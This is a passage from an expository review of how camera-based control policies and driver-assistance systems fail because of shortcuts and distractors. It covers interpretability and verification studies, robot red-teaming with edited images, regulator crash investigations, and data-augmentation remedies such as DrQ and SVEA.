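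The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. It was based on the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached, but measurements showed no substantial relationship between distance and saliency.

Part of the difficulty is that blurring a patch creates an image the game could never draw, and a network's response to it may have little to do with how it plays. Greydanus and colleagues' map of a Pong agent showed it attending to its paddle and hardly at all to the ball, and they inferred that it had overfitted to one predictable opponent. That is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the claims in the survey, because they report no test against a different opponent.

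### Errors of recognition and errors of decision

A policy that fails in a new scene may have missed what matters in the image, or it may have registered it and then acted badly. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure the two separately. They divide the policy into an encoder ρ, which turns the image into a short list of features, and a head π, which chooses an action from those features. If V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, then a particular encoder ρ₀ and head π₀ have

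recognition regret = max_{ρ,π} V(ρ, π) − max_π V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = max_π V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

A policy's total shortfall in reward is the sum of its recognition regret and its decision regret. Recognition regret is the part that would remain even with the best possible head on this encoder. Decision regret is the rest, which could be recovered with a better head.

Hüyük and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three states in which only one gives a reward. The best policy reaches that state, then returns to it on every second step, for a value of 4.263. If the encoder reports a random state 10% of the time, the value with the best head falls to 3.992, a recognition regret of 0.271. If the head also chooses a random action 10% of the time, the value falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

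Retraining the head can fix a policy only if the encoder's features contain the information the task needs. If a robot memorises landmarks instead of detecting obstacles, its features leave out the obstacles, and no new head can recover them. A car whose encoder records the make and model of every other vehicle has all the information it needs, but its head may treat an ordinary traffic situation as new because an unfamiliar model is present. Retraining the head could fix this.

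To estimate the two regrets, Hüyük and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new head. This requires practice and rewards in the new conditions, which are hard to obtain for a physical robot. If the new head trains poorly, the method attributes some of the head's errors to the encoder.

### Interventions inside vision-language-action models

More recent work intervenes on a VLA's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. In activation patching, researchers run a policy on two inputs, copy the activations at one layer from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes.

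*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied this to π0.5 and to GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, at moments sampled from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. The instruction was changed by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object not in the scene, or deleting the text. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction, but much less when the named object was absent. A policy should act differently when asked for an object that isn't there, so the weak reaction suggests that both models rely to some extent on the scene alone.

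The study has limits as a safety test. It compares predicted movements with the original demonstration at isolated moments, so it shows where the instruction influences the action but not whether the policy interprets it correctly. A gradient-based approximation to patching, which needs less compute, agreed closely with the full method for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so developers would have to check it again for each new model.

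In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task, then injected them into the same policy as it acted in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, two other VLAs. On a physical arm, they moved the block from the recorded task 10 to 15 cm and injected the old activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the block's original position and either picked up the wrong block or grasped nothing.

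Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy replays movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move slightly. The injection is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the cross-task experiment, they overwrote two late layers at every step, and the network may have largely determined the movement before those layers. Replaying them could reproduce the old path even in a policy that had used its cameras properly to compute that path. Behavioural tests are more direct. In the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which Grant and colleagues cite, moving objects slightly reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%.

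They also deleted the instructions and measured the following success rates, in percent. The image often reveals the task in LIBERO's "object" tasks but not in its "goal" tasks, which share one scene.

| Policy | Goal tasks | Goal tasks, no instruction | Object tasks | Object tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8 | 12.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 |
| X-VLA | 98.8 | 10.0 | 98.8 | 60.0 |
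| π0.5 | 90.0 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 22.0 |

All three policies need the instruction when the scene is ambiguous. On the object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT barely uses the instruction, as Fei and colleagues also found, while π0.5 loses most of its success without it. Policies with similar scores can thus rely on quite different inputs.

Finding information inside a network does not prove that the network acts on it. Grant and colleagues easily decoded the instruction from the activations even where it had little effect on behaviour. A reconstruction of the activations can also have low error yet omit information the policy needs. When they replaced π0.5's activations with a reconstruction that averaged over the steps of an action chunk, the error was at most 5% by a standard measure, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

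### Sampling conditions for a taxiing aircraft

A search for failures starts from the operating conditions rather than the network. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centreline, and a hand-written controller steers accordingly. The researchers did not know at first which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

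A short program described the range of conditions and drew test cases from it for a flight simulator. Each case had a time between 6 am and 6 pm and one of six cloud types, and a third of the cases had rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

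TaxiNet passed 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. These figures don't estimate failure rates in service, since aircraft rarely start 8 metres off the centreline with the wrong heading. Plotting the results against each condition showed that the system did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off the runway near an intersection that hid the painted lines.

It also performed erratically on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the camera image shortly after noon, and that clouds made the shadow much fainter. They reran the clear-sky test with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. Most claims based on saliency maps lack this kind of experiment.

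They also tested whether the network or the controller caused the failures by rerunning the failed cases with the true position and heading given to the controller. The controller passed every time, so the network's estimates had caused all of those failures. They retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original.

| Training images | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
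|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Even spread over the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. At the intersection, the aircraft usually stayed on the runway but still strayed several metres. The extra images from these two places also worsened performance along the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, adding only intersection images to an existing training set reduced the pass rate from 82% to 73%. Fixing one failure can therefore create others, so developers need to repeat the whole search after each repair. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system.

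### A guarantee that covers generated images

Sampling can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, sought such a proof for a similar taxiing controller. Existing methods divide the input space into cells and check each one, which works for a few inputs but not for images. The controller's images had only 8 × 16 pixels, but splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2¹²⁸ cells.

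Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how visible the centreline dashes are. Joining this generator to the controller gives a single function with four inputs. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the full range of steering commands that any generated image could produce, and from that every cell the aircraft could reach next. A starting cell is safe if no chain of reachable cells leads from it off the runway. Because the calculation overestimates what the aircraft might do, it can prove that a cell is safe but not that it is unsafe.

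The controller passed for every starting position on the runway when the heading error was within 10 degrees, bringing the aircraft close to the centreline within 16 seconds and keeping it there.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. The guarantee therefore does not rule out failures like those Fremont and colleagues found in early light and at an intersection. Strictly speaking, it may not even cover the training images, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from its nearest generated counterpart, and for their chosen generator the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of a line. This check cannot reveal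 conditions missing from the training images.

The underlying obstacle is the difficulty of describing all the images a camera might record. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reported that there was no established method for doing this and that generative models were still the state of the art.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Image generators can also help choose which physical tests to run. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started with photographs a robot arm had taken in normal conditions. They used an image editor to change the lighting or the table's colour or height, or to add a person or an object. They then used a vision-language model to discard edits that did not match the request.

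They then compared the policy's internal features for each edited photograph with its features for normal ones, and flagged the photograph if the features differed too much. They set the threshold so that the share of normal photographs flagged matched the policy's normal failure rate. The predicted success rate under a change is one minus the share of edited photographs flagged. If the method flags 80 of 100 photographs with blue lighting, it predicts 20% success.

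To check the predictions, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on a physical arm, covering two policies and twelve changes. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance could account for much of this difference. The method also ranked the changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. It correctly predicted that a new table height would reduce success far more than a person standing nearby. The new height cut one policy's success to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

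They then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions and continued training one policy on them. Success rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and table. The original policy got no extra data, so the comparison does not show how much the targeting contributed.

The edits have flaws, such as lighting changes that don't move the shadows. But replacing them with real photographs of the changed scenes did not improve the predictions, which were off by 0.20 and 0.21, though this check used only a fifth as many images. A more basic limit is that the method detects unfamiliar images, so it might miss a shortcut like the one in the *CUPID* example, where the robot had seen white backgrounds and stacked books many times and only the combination was misleading.

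### Testing in a learned video model

An edited photograph shows only the start of a task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran the policy in a closed loop inside a video generator. They fine-tuned Google's video model Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given movement. The policy chooses a movement based on the generated images, and the model then generates the next images. People judge whether the robot succeeds in the resulting eight-second video.

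They compared the results with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. They also tested the best version under four kinds of change. Adding small or large soft toys hurt performance least, a coloured cloth on the table hurt it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up hurt it most. The video model predicted that order well, and its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, but a correlation over so few conditions is imprecise. The results support using the video model to choose between policies or to decide what to test on the robot, but not to state a failure rate.

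The videos also showed that the policy, when told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, went for a familiar banana instead. Shortcut learning tends to produce this kind of failure, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal.

Choromanski and colleagues also looked for hazards too dangerous to stage with real people and objects. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The physical robot behaved the same way when they recreated these scenes with props. These examples show that the method can find real faults, but not how many it misses. The model sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere and simulates contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, so it could show failures that wouldn't happen on the real robot and miss some that would.

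### Robustness to lighting at the cost of colour

When a search finds a harmful condition, the obvious repair is to train the policy on similar images. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) found that this can remove one fault by introducing another. On LIBERO's object tasks, the baseline version of SmolVLA succeeded in 89.4% of trials under normal lighting, 7.8% under random spotlights and none under a spotlight chosen to do as much harm as possible. Training another version on images with strong random changes in colour and brightness seemed to solve the problem, with success rates of 89.8%, 91.6% and 93.2% under the same three conditions.

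Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the images, and the second version still succeeded in 90.5% of trials. It had learned to ignore colour, which does not hurt performance in LIBERO because the tasks rarely involve objects that differ only in colour. The baseline's success rate fell to 10.0% on the same test, but this does not prove that it used colour sensibly, since grey images were also unfamiliar to it.

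Training on random colours hurt performance when a physical arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. Under ordinary lighting, the baseline succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the version trained on random colours in 48.8%. The published percentages for that version work out to 39 successes and 37 grasps of the wrong ball, so its choice of ball was about as accurate as chance.

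A third version, trained on images that varied in brightness and saturation but not hue, succeeded in 95.0% of trials under ordinary lighting and 88.8% under the harmful spotlight. The same training raised π0.5's success rate from 18.8% to 55.0% under the harmful spotlight, but only from 47.5% to 51.3% under ordinary lighting. Even when trained without altered images, π0.5 chose between the balls almost at random under ordinary lighting, and Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is responsible.

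A search over lighting alone would not have exposed the colour-blind policy. On a physical task with only one ball, the colour-blind and hue-preserving policies each succeeded in 67.5% of trials under the harmful spotlight, while the baseline never succeeded.

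## What investigations of deployed systems show

Accident investigators rarely establish which feature of an image a network relied on. That takes an experiment, such as when Fremont and colleagues switched off the aircraft's shadow and reran their test. A regulator usually has only complaints, crash records and the manufacturer's answers to its questions. These can show when camera-based systems fail and how much harm follows, but they are consistent with several explanations for the failures.

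Two US agencies publish findings on such failures in cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. Its investigations begin with a preliminary evaluation, move to an engineering analysis if the problem looks real and serious, and can end in a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and can only recommend changes.

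The table lists the agencies' main inquiries into needless braking, poor visibility and stopped vehicles. All concern driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a human driver must supervise it. The figures come from the agencies' own documents, except those for Comma's add-on device, which come from *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

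| System and problem | State of the inquiry | Vehicles | Crashes | Deaths | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, unexpected braking | Closed June 2026 | 695,000 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, poor visibility | Engineering analysis since March 2026 | 3,203,754 | 9 | 1 | Suspected: no warning, or a late one, that the cameras cannot see well |
| Tesla Autopilot, driver attention | Closed April 2024 after a recall | 2,031,220 | 467 | 14 | Weak controls on driver attention |
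| Ford BlueCruise, stationary cars (NTSB) | Report published March 2026 | – | 2 | 3 | Inattentive or impaired drivers who relied too much on the automation |
| Comma openpilot, stopped or slow vehicles | Preliminary evaluation since September 2026 | about 30,000 | 5 | 3 | None yet |

### Braking for nothing

In late 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners complained that their new cars braked on open highways for no visible reason, which they called phantom braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. A car that loses 20 mph in one second is braking almost as hard as its tyres allow. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

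Of these problems, phantom braking most resembles a reaction to a distractor, because a car should not brake for a harmless mark on the road. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and a shadow did mislead the aircraft system that Fremont and colleagues tested. But people do a lot of highway driving in sunshine, so the complaints would implicate shadows only if sunshine were more common in them than in highway driving generally. NHTSA does not make that comparison or identify a cause.

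Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data could be explained by the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar can show that no obstacle is present when a camera system misclassifies a shadow as one. However, the switch also required new software, so either the loss of radar or the new software could have caused the braking.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars braked unexpectedly. Complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, the day it opened the inquiry, and NHTSA notes that they coincided with a recall and media coverage. NHTSA's opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives the later figure as 354. By the end of the inquiry, NHTSA had 1,182 incidents in its own files, and Tesla had supplied 25,731, about 22 times as many.

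Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

NHTSA does not describe what the updates changed. One way to reduce phantom braking is to require a higher detection score before the car brakes. Suppose a detector scores each possible obstacle from 0 to 1 and the car brakes for anything above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would stop the car from braking for a shadow that scores 0.6, but also for a dimly lit stationary car that scores 0.65. Fewer false alarms therefore do not prove that a network has stopped responding to a distractor, and the car may also miss more obstacles.

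### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, still with one death. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect that conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

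Glare does not fit the definition of a distractor, because it changes the right action. When glare blocks the camera's view, the car should slow down or hand over to the driver. Glare may also hide the vehicle ahead completely, so that no network could find it in the image. The recorded images could help to settle whether this happened. If a person can spot the vehicle in the frames that the network received, the network failed to use information that was there. NHTSA's summary reports no such check.

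The inquiry centres on a run-time monitor, a separate component that watches the system and triggers a warning when failure looks likely. Tesla introduced one to detect impaired cameras when it stopped using radar. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it sent NHTSA a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update.

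The engineering analysis covers about 800,000 more cars than the preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA plans to examine six more recent incidents. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Electrek, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026, including one for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar saves us". NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the warning about impaired cameras from red to yellow and removed its sound.

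Updates can improve this kind of monitor. NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into a feature that lets owners summon a parked Tesla by remote control, after Tesla released six updates to help the cars detect blocked cameras. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that later updates made the cars less likely to miss a blocked camera in wet and snowy conditions. But one summoned car had failed to detect a gate arm across a parking garage exit, and better detection of blocked cameras would not help with such a failure if the camera's view was clear.

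### Stopped vehicles

The largest set of crashes comes from the inquiry into Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the rest, the car left the road, 145 times on slippery surfaces and 111 times after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

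NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled every car that had it to improve the warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency's conclusion about driver attention explains why the drivers did not step in, but not why the system failed to avoid 211 collisions.

The NTSB investigated two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), one driver failed to respond because of distraction by the car's screen, and the other because of a combination of impairment, probable phone use and speeding.

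In both crashes, the car in front of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. One of the Fords was going 74.7 mph. At that speed, a car needs about 70 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so an obstacle that appears from behind another car leaves little room to stop. The NTSB also judged that avoiding a stationary car at highway speed in the dark was probably beyond the capabilities of Ford's collision-avoidance systems at the time.

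NHTSA's own inquiry into BlueCruise found a potential for false detection of stationary objects at longer distances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*. This could lead to the same trade-off as phantom braking. If a system often mistakes distant objects for stopped cars, its designers can make it ignore doubtful detections, but it may then ignore a real car until it is too close.

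Comma sells a device that owners can fit to many ordinary cars to let its open-source software, openpilot, control the steering and speed. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes that killed three people and injured 11. Lambert reports that NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged during "multiple crashes", and that it may not have adequately detected or responded to vehicles in its lane.

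One of the fatal crashes seems to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The car was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers modified, so the fault may not lie in Comma's own software.

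A car's failure to stop for a stationary vehicle doesn't by itself show that its network relied on a distractor. Comma warns on its website that a stationary vehicle in the lane can affect the performance of its cruise control, and that openpilot deliberately limits how hard the car brakes. A car that brakes half as hard needs twice the distance to stop, so it can hit a vehicle that its network detected in good time.

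### Faults in perception and faults in a whole policy

In 2025, Rivian recalled 24,214 cars because their hands-free system could misidentify the vehicle ahead (Claims Journal, 2025). Rivian found the defect after an incident in which the system misclassified a slow vehicle, and fixed it with a software update (Claims Journal, 2025). The published account describes the perception fault unusually clearly, but does not identify which part of the image caused the misclassification.

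Investigators can find a wrong label only if the system produces labels. Many driving systems have a perception module that turns images into a list of objects, and separate software that decides how to drive around them. Investigators can use a log of that list to check whether the system missed a vehicle or detected it and responded badly. An end-to-end policy uses a single network to turn images into a planned path or into steering and braking, and it may never produce such a list. Investigators would then have to rerun the network on edited versions of the recorded images and see which edits change its output.

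NHTSA's account of the FSD crashes refers to vehicles that the system lost track of or never detected, but it does not describe how Tesla's software turns images into actions. Failing to detect or track a vehicle could therefore have caused a crash, or it could only be a sign that other parts of the network had the same difficulty.

### Emergency lights as a suspected mechanism

Emergency vehicles often stand in traffic lanes with bright lights flashing. *PaniCar* (2025), a study by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, found that these lights can disrupt car detection. A detector's confidence that a car is present can rise and fall as the lights flash, and can drop below the threshold for detection. The tests included five commercial driver-assistance systems of the simplest kind, which use a single camera.

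Comparing detection of emergency vehicles with and without flashing lights is close to a direct test of invariance. A car standing in the lane is an obstacle whether or not its lights are flashing, so a system that only needs to avoid hitting it should detect it equally well in both cases. The lights may have been unfamiliar to the networks, so the result does not show that the networks had learned a shortcut. The researchers found no comprehensive set of images of emergency vehicles with their lights on at night, which suggests that networks seldom train on such scenes. Bright lights also cause camera flare, which can hide part of the vehicle, so some of the effect may come from lost information.

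Testing the detector alone cannot show whether the flicker would cause a crash, because that depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second, the lights flash twice a second, and the detector misses the car for a third of each flash cycle. It would then detect the car for ten frames in a row. Software that requires five consecutive detections before braking would brake, but software that requires 15 never would.

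The researchers also propose a remedy, Caracetamol. They required it to keep up with 30 to 60 frames a second, leave detection of other objects intact, and be cheap enough to add to existing cars with one camera. To make up for the missing photographs, they added flashing lights to ordinary driving images, partly by hand and partly with an image-generating network.

The mechanism could have played a part in the Louisiana crash, but it cannot explain the BlueCruise crashes, in which the stationary vehicles were ordinary cars. Fortune (2022) reports that a Tesla update in the autumn of 2021 had already improved Autopilot's detection of emergency lights in low light. A system could recognise the lights as a reason to slow down without being able to detect a car despite them, or the reverse.

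### Driverless taxis and missed signals

Driverless taxis have no supervising driver, so driver inattention cannot explain their failures. In the best-documented recent case, NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo taxi in Atlanta had failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall in December.

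On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The update did not eliminate the fault, and NHTSA is still trying to identify the cause. The update may still have helped, since the period after it may have been longer and more people were probably watching for such incidents by then.

When a school bus's lights and stop arm signal cars to stop, a car that drives past has failed to act on a relevant feature. Its policy may have learned a shortcut, such as moving whenever the surrounding traffic moves. But another vehicle may have hidden the stop arm, or a planning rule may have handled school buses wrongly. The causes are also uncertain in an inquiry that NHTSA opened in October 2025 into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using FSD. The inquiry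 initially covered 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Other investigations concern even broader kinds of behaviour. In 2026, NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes, with one injury, of automated cars that use Avride's software. It is examining how competently the cars change lanes and respond to other vehicles. In July 2026, it also identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA Calls Out Autonomous Cars For Interfering With First Responders*). A car can get in the way of a fire engine because it fails to recognise it, or because it recognises it but stops in the wrong place.

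### What companies have to report

Much of this record exists because of a standing order that NHTSA issued in June 2021 and revised in March 2025. It requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or with driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. Companies must report crashes that meet specified criteria within five days of learning of them, and other crashes of automated vehicles monthly. The order doesn't cover incidents that end without a crash, such as most phantom braking, so NHTSA learns of these mainly through complaints and its own inquiries.

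The reporting deadline starts only when the company knows about the crash. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but Ford had not designed that system to transmit crash information. The NTSB found that manufacturers also use different sources for their reports, and that NHTSA's data are therefore probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

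The counts also do not give a failure rate. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars could reflect a very rare fault, or a common one in conditions that drivers seldom meet with FSD switched on. Calculating a rate would require knowing how far the cars drove in glare or fog with the system engaged. The counts also cannot be compared directly between companies, because a company whose cars transmit more data will find more crashes to report. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's statistics from these reports with a note that they are not safety claims.

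Many of the reported crashes also provide little evidence about the system's vision. NHTSA found that the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of crashes with automated driving engaged. Anyone using such data in a safety case has to separate these crashes from those in which the policy chose the wrong movement.

Outsiders can rarely check what caused a crash. The standing order requires only basic information about each crash, enough for NHTSA to decide which ones to follow up. Without the images the network received, nobody outside the company can rerun the network on the same input.

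The standing order covers road vehicles, not warehouse robots, drones or household machines. Other US rules require reports of some accidents involving these machines. Employers must report a worker's death to the workplace safety regulator within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24. Commercial drone pilots must report serious injuries, and property damage above $500, to the aviation regulator within ten days. Makers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. These duties depend mainly on the harm or the hazard, so a robot that drops a box because the lighting changed may be missing from all of these records if nobody is hurt.

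## Trials of remedies in the training data

Remedies in the training data vary an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a wall, independently of the right action, so that relying on the feature does not help a policy predict that action. Engineers can record demonstrations in more rooms, randomize a simulator or use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images.

In the cart example, the marker tracked the cart's distance. Suppose the engineer adds a copy of every demonstration, changing the marker to show a random number but keeping the control input the same. Any weight on the marker now causes errors on the copies, so only w_x = −0.9 and w_z = 0 fit the data exactly.

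This works only if the altered feature really is irrelevant. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, write the condition as

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)

where s is what the policy observes, a is an action, f is the alteration and ν its random setting. Q is the value of the action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. The alteration must leave the value of every action unchanged. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a picture of a road while keeping the command "steer left" teaches a car to steer the wrong way.

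### Small shifts of the image

DrQ, introduced by Kostrikov and colleagues, adds 4 pixels to each side of an 84 × 84 image by repeating the edge pixels, then crops a random 84 × 84 window. This shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction, giving 81 possible versions of each image. DrQ draws a new crop each time it reuses the image in training.

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, studied a similar method, RAD, which cuts a random 84 × 84 window from a 100 × 100 image. The agents see several frames at once so that they can judge speed, and RAD crops them all in the same place to preserve the apparent motion. A random crop hides the edges of the image and moves its contents. The researchers tested these effects separately and found that moving the contents produced the benefit, while hiding the edges did almost nothing. After 500,000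 steps, a simulated walker scored 918 with RAD and 42 with the same learning algorithm on unaltered images.

DrQ also uses the shifts to steady its value estimates. Agents of this kind learn Q partly from their own predictions. The training target for an action is the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the situation that followed, and DrQ averages that value over K shifted copies of the next image:

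y = r + γ · (1/K) Σ_k Q(f(s′, ν_k), a_k)

where r is the reward, γ the discount, s′ the next observation and a_k the action that the policy chooses for copy k. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network values two shifted copies at 50 and 54. Either copy alone would give a target of 50.5 or 54.5, and the average gives 52.5. DrQ then trains the network to predict this target from several shifted copies of the current image. Kostrikov and colleagues used two copies in each place.

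These gains in learning speed and final score were measured in the training scene and do not imply robustness to distractors. Shifting the image moves the background along with everything else, so the background's colour and pattern remain as predictive as before. Kostrikov and colleagues report a score of 921 for the walker in its training scene. In tests with random new colours, *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* measured 520 for the same method.

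### Strong alterations and unstable training

Engineers need stronger alterations to make colours and backgrounds uninformative. Random convolution passes the image through a small random filter that changes its colours and textures. Random overlay blends the image in equal parts with an unrelated photograph.

Such alterations can ruin value learning. Suppose the network estimates the value of the next situation as 50 from the unaltered image but 20 from a recoloured copy. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the same action is then 50.5 or 20.8, depending on which image is sampled. The network trains on these conflicting targets and uses its new estimates to compute the next ones, so the errors can compound. The altered images can also dominate training, which makes the estimates worse even for unaltered images.

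SVEA, the remedy that the same paper proposes, computes the target q from the unaltered next image only. It then trains the network to predict q from both versions of the current image, by minimizing

½ (Q(s, a) − q)² + ½ (Q(s_aug, a) − q)²

where s_aug is the altered copy. The part of the network that chooses actions trains on unaltered images alone. It becomes more robust because it shares an image encoder with the part that estimates values.

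SODA, from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, trains the policy and the value estimates only on lightly cropped images. It uses strongly altered images only in a separate task, where the shared encoder learns to predict the features of the original image from an altered copy.

The table shows success rates in percent for a simulated arm that had to reach a mark or push a cube to it. The new scenes varied the camera, colours, lighting and background.

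| Training method | Reach, training scene | Reach, new scenes | Push, training scene | Push, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ (shifts only) | 100 | 60 | 76 | 26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59 | 77 | 13 | 12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100 | 89 | 72 | 48 |

Adding random convolution to DrQ improved reaching in new scenes, but the agent hardly learned to push. SVEA kept most of the pushing skill and nearly doubled success at pushing in new scenes, though it still failed there more than half the time.

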